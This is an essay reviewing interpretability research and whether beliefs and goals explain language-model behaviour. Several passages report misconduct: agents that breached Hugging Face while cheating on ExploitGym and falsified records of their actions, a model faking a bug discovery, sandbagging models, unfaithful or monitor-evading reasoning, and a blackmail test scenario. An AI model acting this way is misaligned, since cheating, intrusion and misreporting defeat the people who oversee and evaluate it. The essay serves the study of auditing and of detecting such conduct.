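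But networks don't have to store everything linearly. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use what are called onion representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's place in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a pretrained large language model holds a causal variable non-linearly, though some features in these models need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify preferring linear translations, even though their results make it tempting. They call this a dilemma, because researchers who allow only linear translations may miss an algorithm that the network carries out, while those who allow any translation can find one that it doesn't.

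The restriction may not even rule out spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the incorrect grammar rule that the verb should be "is" if the subject is a man and "are" if it is a woman. Suppose a model has one direction, g, whose value is −1 for men and 1 for women, and another, n, whose value makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. With invented numbers, a sentence about one man gives (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and a sentence about one woman gives (1, −0.5), so the model correctly writes "is" for both.

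If we patch only the sum g + n from the woman's sentence into the man's, the sum rises from −1.5 to 0.5. The difference g − n stays at −0.5, so g becomes 0, n becomes 0.5, and the model outputs "are". A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb.

This works like the illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described, but it is harder to detect because n does control the verb on ordinary inputs, and 0.5 could be a normal value for it in sentences about several people. The patch puts the model into a state that occurs often, but never in response to a sentence about one man.

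The 2026 paper proves that a linear translation of this kind exists whenever three conditions hold. One direction has to separate the two kinds of input, with one kind above d and the other below −d. Another has to steer the output, with one result above s and the other below −s. The third condition concerns noise. To carry any input across to the other output, the translation may need to move it by m + s, where m is the largest value that any input has along the steering direction. The two kinds of input differ by at least 2d, so the translation has to amplify their difference by (m + s)/2d. It amplifies the differences *within* each kind by the same factor, and these must not push an input over the steering threshold by accident. So the paper requires

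spread × (m + s)/2d < gap

where the spread is the largest difference within a kind, and the gap is the smallest distance from any input to a steering threshold. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues found the false agreement rule in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. That result is harmless because nobody would seriously propose the rule, but they also tested an algorithm that researchers had proposed, in which a model adds numbers such as 27 and 64 by computing whether to carry a one. Llama 3.1 8B gets such sums right over 99% of the time. If we patch in the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't reliably produce this result, but the slightly more flexible combination of a rotation and a linear map could.

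To see why, the researchers set the model's two learned coordinates to many different values and recorded its answers. For a genuine rule, that a verb agrees in number with its subject, each kind of input already lay in the region that produced its output. For the carry, as for the false rule, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular one changed the answer. The researchers could also use the separating direction to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. This is good evidence against the proposed feature at that layer, but Llama could still store a carry elsewhere or in another form.

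### Requiring representation

Another proposal is that a network carries out an algorithm only if its states represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. Geiger and colleagues take three conditions for representation from work by Harding. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

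The condition about use would exclude the cases above. The idle variable D₁ carries information about the first pair, and direction g carries information about gender, but neither model uses that information for the output in question. But we find out whether a system uses some information by changing it and seeing what happens, and what counts as changing it depends on the translation. Under the translation that defines B₁ and B₂ for the idle circuit, changing B₁ does change the output. The condition therefore can't settle which translations to allow unless we have an independent account of what a state represents.

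The condition about error has a similar difficulty. Suppose a network matches the algorithm for two pairs, except that one pair of unequal inputs puts it into the state it normally has for equal ones, and it then answers wrongly. A slightly more complicated algorithm, with this exception built in, matches the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair as equal, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one. We may have good reasons to, but they concern what makes a good explanation, and we would need to state them separately.

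### Predicting what happens next

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result. They hold that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation, however strange, makes the interventions match. This is a real fact about the network, because we can use the translation to control the network as if it were running the algorithm, but it may not explain much. They think we could hardly ask for more if we cared only about one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. Usually, though, we have seen only a small sample of what a network does and want to know what it will do with other inputs or after further training.

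They therefore judge a computational explanation by how well it generalises. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also solve it with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, the original explanation was too strong. A network can generalise this way only if its own processing turns new inputs into the right values of the algorithm's variables, and a contrived translation gives no reason to expect that it will.

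Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this standard. When they trained a flexible translation for the name task on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised what to do with particular names. Huang and colleagues have also used variables found with linear translations to predict how models behave on altered versions of a task.

Generalisation is a matter of degree, and even the hand-built network fails on some inputs. On inputs of 0 and 1 it matches the algorithm under every patch. On (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the answer should be "same". But k₁ is 199, k₃ is 200 and k₄ is 1, which gives y = 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "different". The network goes wrong whenever one pair's distance is more than 199 times the other's, as long as neither distance is 0. It still carries out the algorithm within a range, and an explanation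 ought to give that range.

Testing a feature on new inputs is not enough. The parasite features worked on inputs held back from training, because a direction that separates men from women will also separate nouns that weren't used to find it. The feature for carrying worked on held-back inputs too. But a model that relies on a feature should also do worse without it, and the carrying feature did less well on this test. When Sutter and colleagues removed both learned coordinates, Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Other parts of the model might have made up for the loss, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small, so this is strong evidence but not proof that Llama adds without the feature.

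## Can beliefs, goals and reasons explain a model's behaviour without its mechanism?

Most people who ask why a model did something expect a reason, such as that it wanted to pass a test or believed the user was a child, rather than a description of its internal mechanism. These reasons are whole-system explanations, and whether they can be true without the model having any particular mechanism depends on what it takes to have a belief.

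### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we calculate the states of its circuits. From the design stance, we follow its program, assuming that it works as intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People who play against such a computer take the intentional stance because the other two are far too slow.

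In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour reliably and in many kinds of situation. He expected some internal organisation to explain why this method works, but he didn't require any particular one.

Dennett denied that beliefs exist only in the observer's mind. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list. For example, suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits alternates between 0 and 1 except for 30 errors. The alternating pattern is real despite the errors, because we can describe the string more briefly by giving the pattern and the position of each error. Each position takes about ten digits, so the whole description takes a little over 300 digits instead of 1,000.

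Beliefs and desires are supposed to be patterns of this kind in behaviour. Dennett imagined Martians who predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares in General Motors. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with different movements, and with the same effect on the market. This resembles Yablo's point about the pigeon that pecks at red things. If a model would have acted the same way however its network stored a belief, the details of storage don't help explain the act.

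An ascription can fail this test without anyone looking inside the model. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2023 example in which Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether someone understands false beliefs. Tomer Ullman then showed that the model did much worse after small changes to the stories, even though they required the same inference. The claim that the model understands what other people believe was therefore a poor predictor of its answers. But Millière and Buckner also point out that people make mistakes in things they understand, so an error doesn't always show that a capacity is missing. Someone who takes the intentional stance has to decide which errors are noise in a pattern and which show that there is no pattern. Dennett accepted that two observers might decide differently and that sometimes no further fact would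 make one of them right.

### Do beliefs depend on what is inside?

Block's machine, which only looks up its replies in a stored list, is an objection to this view. If it could converse sensibly without being intelligent, behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent or, presumably, what it believes.

A defender of Dennett can reply that no real network could store such a list. If we can use the intentional stance to predict a network well across many new situations, the network must be organised more economically, so successful prediction is still good evidence of belief. This reply is sound about evidence, but anyone who makes it concedes part of Block's point. If prediction matters because it is evidence of the right sort of organisation, then looking inside the network could show that an ascription of belief was wrong.

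In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), Alex Grzankowski makes a similar argument against a Microsoft study that judged GPT-4's intelligence from its answers. He argues that intelligence and understanding depend partly on how a system produces its answers, and that tests of the answers don't reveal this. He concludes that researchers should find out what a model's activations represent and which algorithms it carries out.

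Grzankowski doesn't claim to know which processes are necessary or sufficient for understanding, and a critic can object that without knowing this we can't tell whether we have found such a process. Functional analysis, as Drayson describes it, should end with parts that have no beliefs. So someone who examines a network's internals and finds only attention heads that copy tokens hasn't shown that the network has no beliefs, just as finding only neurons in a brain wouldn't show that a person has none.

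David Chalmers wants to read beliefs and goals from a model's internals as well as its behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that we explain people mainly by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, and will probably need to explain AI systems the same way. He challenges researchers to achieve "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change. A log might show that a model has the goal of passing a test and is 90% confident that someone will read its working. Sparse autoencoders don't yet provide this. They may find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but we can't tell from that feature whether the model believes that the bridge is red or intends to mention it.

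Dennett gives the example of a designer who said that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was true and useful to an opponent, although it was not written anywhere in the program and the habit resulted from many other rules. A log of explicitly stored attitudes would leave this belief out. Chalmers can include it because he allows behaviour as evidence, but then some entries in the log will correspond to no identifiable state inside the model.

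Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) for counting an internal state as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the state usually tracks the truth on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** the values it takes fit together, so a claim with a probability of 0.8 has a negation with a probability of about 0.2.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state marks what the model takes to be true in geography, chemistry and other subjects.
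- **Use:** what the model does depends on the state.

The two researchers had reason to ask for more than accuracy, because in 2023 they had found that probes that separated true from false statements well often failed once the statements contained "not".

Accuracy and coherence are close to what the intentional stance assumes of any rational agent, so Dennett could accept them as descriptions of the pattern in a model's behaviour. Uniformity and use concern the model's internal states. People are often inaccurate and inconsistent, so the conditions can hold only to a degree, and it isn't obvious how much of each a belief requires. But use seems essential to explanation. If we say a model refused a request because it thought the request was a trick, we imply it might have acted differently without that thought, so a state that had no effect on the refusal couldn't explain it.

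### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to be working alone on ExploitGym, a test in which it had to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the attack by what the agents believed and wanted. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the report at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research.

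The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board where they could work together. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted the flags. They didn't, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

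The agents spent days on ways to fake a legitimate success, which makes much more sense given their false belief than given how the test really worked. The attack also fits that belief, because they hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked.

METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts or answers. The analysis did not use activations. An AI model tagged every motive it detected in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose understanding the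 scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

These counts are rough. METR didn't have time to check them in detail, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, was one of the models involved in the attack. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their actions, although the cases METR found were small tests.

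The agents' actions fit the motive too, so the explanation doesn't rest on the counts alone. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's servers also hosted the programs it was meant to break into, and told other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

The agents' false belief about the scorer explains a great deal of behaviour that would otherwise be puzzling, but the evidence is less clear on whether they cared about helping one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest, and called this altruistic in their reasoning. But an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. Wanting to help its peers and obeying whoever assigns it work would often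 lead an agent to do the same thing.

Experiments could distinguish between these motives without access to activations. Researchers could tell new agents truthfully that nobody will check how they obtained the flag, and see whether they submit it at once. They could also vary whether a message on the board asks for help or only describes another agent's difficulty. METR couldn't run such tests because OpenAI had withdrawn the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

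### What a model says about its own arithmetic

A model may also explain itself when asked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, includes a case where the explanation was wrong. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it output 95. When they asked how it got this, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

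The researchers found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The researchers found no step that carried a 1 from the units to the tens. The model had described the method that people learn at school and write about, and its description didn't mention the two pathways.

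To trace the pathways, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs and followed how its features affected one another on a given prompt. They then checked the result by suppressing some of the features in the original model. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly and may sometimes compute the same result in a different way. The method also doesn't explain why each attention head attends where it does. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Sutter and colleagues' later evidence against a proposed carrying feature is another reason for caution, but it comes from one layer of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

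The study contradicts a claim about *how* Claude added, which only the internals could confirm or refute. A whole-system explanation of the answer may still be true, such as that Claude said "95" because the user asked for a sum and it can add. People make similar mistakes about their own processes. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the rightmost pair, but said they chose it for its quality. We still explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, but we put less trust in their accounts of the processes behind their choices.

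### Concepts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it *can* report. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

where h(layer, t) is the residual stream at that layer and at token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The average runs over positions in the text and over 1,000 varied prompts. Multiplying J by the matrix that converts the final vector into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. When an activation lies far along the "spider" direction, the model is readier, on average, to say "spider"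 at some point. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts that the model could mention if the occasion arose, even if it doesn't mention them now.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" never appears in the text, but the direction for it is active in the middle layers. When researchers swapped it with the direction for "ant", the model answered "6". The swap exchanges the activation's values along the two directions. If the directions are perpendicular and the values are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. In 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

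Swapping the middle concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8". The researchers also used average activations to find the middle concepts, and split each into a part that the word directions could express and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the word directions fixed.

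Not everything the model does depends on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It must have had information about the language in some other form, which it used to continue the text but not to answer questions.

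Stephen Stich drew a similar distinction in 1978 between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Drayson recommends it for sorting states, rather than explanations, into personal and subpersonal. Unlike subdoxastic states, beliefs are normally open to consciousness and combine freely with other beliefs in reasoning. The word directions resemble beliefs in that the model can report them and use them in many kinds of inference. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the comparison doesn't require one.

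The study links the two kinds of explanation more closely than the addition study does. "It answered 8 because it was thinking of a spider" is a whole-system explanation, and the swap tests it by changing an identified internal state, which in Herrmann and Levinstein's terms is a test of use. A further experiment tests something like uniformity by swapping one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and continents, then doing the same with months, animals and numbers. The answer for the swapped-in item came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

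But "spider" is a concept, not a belief. The word "fake" was active when Sonnet 4.5 read an artificial test scenario, apparently because the model recognised that the scenario wasn't real. It was also active when another model, Opus 4.6, was about to insert a fabricated bug into code and present it as a discovery. The same word accompanied a belief in one case and an intention in the other, and the researchers relied on the context to tell which. Chalmers's thought logging is supposed to fill this gap. The researchers' method also misses concepts that take more than one token, and swaps worked poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way.

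Another experiment tested a reason the model itself gave. In an artificial scenario, an assistant reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its reasoning said that the situation was a test. To see whether this suspicion explained its good behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed 28 directions for tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In the other 167 it still refrained, mostly on ethical grounds. Its suspicion therefore made some difference but doesn't explain most of its good behaviour. Removing that many directions may disturb more than one belief, so the 13 blackmail attempts are weaker evidence about the role of suspicion than the 167 runs in which the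 model refrained.

### When stated reasons explain

When Claude described how it had added 36 and 59, it had already given the answer, so the description couldn't have helped to produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input. If the answer depends on the written steps in the way the text implies, the text is part of how the model produced the answer and can explain it. The text may be a rationalisation, even if it looks sensible, if the model would have given the same answer without those steps.

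In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning left out a hint that had changed the answer.

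However, a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) repeated such experiments with hints that the models could use only by working through several steps. The models' reasoning then showed what they were doing. They could learn to hide it, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed instructions written by people.

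Ablation experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support the same distinction with internal evidence. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. The researchers interpret this to mean that writing lets the model keep intermediate results in the text instead of in its activations. Even unwritten steps sometimes match what a model would naturally say. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 peaked in that order across successive layers. An explanation that listed those three numbers would have been correct, unlike the one about carrying the 1.

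The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a good case for taking stated reasons seriously. Their plans ran for days and needed many written steps. They described their cheating openly, and METR found that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though they tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scorer. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI says it tries not to train models on the content of their chains of thought, so training puts less pressure on the models to make that text look good.

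These conditions may not last. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a stated motive will need more support from experiments that change the model's beliefs through its prompt or activations.

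## Does looking inside help in practice, compared with testing from outside?

Several studies have used both internal methods and outside tests to answer the same question about a model. The results depend heavily on which outside test is the baseline. An internal method that looks impressive next to a weak test may add nothing to a strong one.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A model that does well on familiar prompts may fail when someone rewords them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal variables predict these failures better than its outputs do. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The five tasks included the name task, questions about whether a price falls within a given range, and multiple-choice exam questions.

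They first used distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to find where the model keeps a variable from a proposed algorithm. In the name task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Their stronger method, counterfactual simulation, patches this variable from a new prompt into k other prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the answer to the new prompt is its first name, and one of the other prompts is about Alice and Tom, with "Tom" as the answer. After the patch the model should say "Alice", because hers is the first name in that sentence. The score for the new prompt is

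score = (patches that give the answer the algorithm predicts) / k

A low score suggests the model hasn't computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is less likely to be right.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's values, and the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. An activation near the border between "first" and "second" scores about one half.

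Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, measured by its output token probabilities, and with an ordinary probe, a linear classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe uses activations at the end of the prompt, regardless of what those activations do in the model. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence and simulation, the table shows the best version of each that they tried.

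| Test | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices in another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions with a distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

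The simpler methods are competitive on familiar inputs and sometimes better, but counterfactual simulation came first in eight of ten tests on altered inputs. Value probing was less reliable, with an AUC of only 0.611 on names from another language.

Some of the benefit comes just from knowing which activations to use. When the researchers trained the ordinary probe on the activations that carry the variable, instead of those at the end of the prompt, its AUC on the unfamiliar names rose from 0.607 to 0.806. These results also count against the general claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) that poor performance on shifted data is the main limitation of mechanistic methods.

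The researchers needed to locate only one or a few variables, not a full circuit, but they did need a good account of the task. For the exam questions, all they had was the multiple-choice format that questions on law and algebra share, and simulation had little or no advantage there. They also left out an obvious outside test, asking the same question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree. Simulation already runs the model k times per prediction, so this test would take about as much compute. The study shows that causal knowledge can beat confidence scores and blind probing, but the best outside method might have done better than either of those.

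### Finding a secret of a known kind

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third answered as if the user were a woman or, in another version, a man. A smaller language model acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and guessed the secret from a single exchange and the evidence each method supplied.

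The two main inside methods were the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder. The logit lens applies a model's last step to activations from a middle layer, to show which words those activations already make likely. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, an earlier paper from 2025, had used it on a model that hinted at the word "smile" without ever saying it. The word's probability peaked in layers 30 to 37.

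On ordinary prompts, both methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of evidence from the original model, before it learned the secret, mostly didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. This control shows that the auditor wasn't just benefiting from having more text to read.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, outside methods did best. Techniques that have the model continue a partly written text exposed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Inside methods still beat the bare transcript in those two settings, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. Nearly every method did poorly on the secret word.

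The inside methods supplied a readable signal, but nobody traced how the models used their secrets. An auditor who only wants to know the secret doesn't need to know how the model uses it. The training data matter more for interpreting the result. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model on little except the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it and made the inside methods unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as many unrelated examples.

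### Auditing without knowing what to look for

Auditors often don't know what kind of problem they are looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four human teams investigate it. Three of them found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This exercise shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

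Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

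Outside testing failed mainly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. Two networks can behave alike but work differently, so a good enough imitation leaves little evidence in the answers. Linear probes for deception identified one sandbagger across many tests, but they also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust the probes. These probes detect a signal correlated with deception, so anything else that produces the signal will trigger them.

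In a second phase the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. Such training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the auditors still got only two of the five right. It requires access to the weights but no understanding of them, so it is neither testing from outside nor explaining from inside.

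### A benchmark with 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each audit afresh. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each version learned its behaviour either from sample conversations or from documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods, one more effective than the other. Using all four combinations for each behaviour produced 56 models.

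The agent could always chat with the model, and in all but one condition it had an extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Automated text continuation | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Automated replies with a supplied beginning | 51.6% |
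| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, which supplies transcripts of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

On average, the five inside tools barely changed the success rate overall, because their gains and losses on equally sized groups of models nearly cancelled. They raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference to models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was the worst of the five tools, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

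The ranking partly reflects how the tools were engineered. The three leading methods were no better than plain chat when the agent had to operate them itself, and the agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Success rose when a second model automatically generated many varied inputs. The researchers expect that better agents may need less of this help, and they used Haiku 4.5, which was already a fairly small model at the time.

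Inside tools helped in some cases. For example, some models expressed doubts about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Among the document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, the agent exposed this behavior in one of 16 runs using plain chat, eight using a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. With two of the automated outside tools, it succeeded in 15.

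The autoencoder's features about AI governance gave the agent a topic to ask about, and the agent then established the behaviour by questioning the model. In another model, which faked solutions to impossible coding problems, the autoencoder's features pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the behaviour. In both cases, the internal evidence suggested what to investigate but did not explain the behaviour by itself.

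### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

AuditBench can't score a method on a model's natural faults, because nobody has a complete list of them. Planting a behaviour solves this problem but leaves traces that can favour either inside or outside methods. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small and easily read part of a model's activations, which would give inside methods an advantage. Text continuation, an outside method, succeeded in more than 80% of audits on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles the training that planted the behaviour. When the training used conversations and the stronger method of preventing confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

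Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbagging models to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that hid an ability without being trained to might leave a plan in its chain of thought.

Models sometimes barely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing its own method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The method worked on all seven, but their behaviour was already easy to trigger. AuditBench's main results come from larger Llama models, so the screening doesn't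 overturn them. It is still a reason to check that a behaviour exists before blaming an auditor for missing it.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing how a fine-tuned model differs from its original. In one, a language model reads pairs of answers and summarises the differences. In the other, a separate model reads the answers, and a sparse autoencoder is used to find features that one set of answers activates more often. The autoencoder is never applied to the two models being compared, so both methods test them from outside.

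The two methods were about equally accurate. The plain summaries described behaviour ("provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful"), while the autoencoder's descriptions tended to be about particular words or punctuation. Only the plain method revealed that one fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

Neither method found a model's planted assumption that its user was a woman. The assumption could affect the answers to only a few of the 1,000 everyday prompts, and the model never stated it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the internals might have revealed it, which is plausible. But Cywiński and colleagues had exposed the same kind of secret from outside, using prompts chosen for the purpose and an auditor who knew that the secret was a gender. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against broad sampling of ordinary conversations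 than against outside testing in general.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They had hoped that a detector built from a few interpretable features would be less likely to rely on accidental correlations, and so would work better on harmful requests disguised in new ways. But ordinary linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, and the detectors based on autoencoders did worse. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

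Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from many datasets. Probes that used autoencoder features sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also do other jobs for which autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data. The team later wrote that they had been "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they worked hard on the baselines. Earlier successes, such as other researchers' use of autoencoder features to remove bias from classifiers, are therefore hard to judge. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each such study examined one example and that the baselines varied in rigour.

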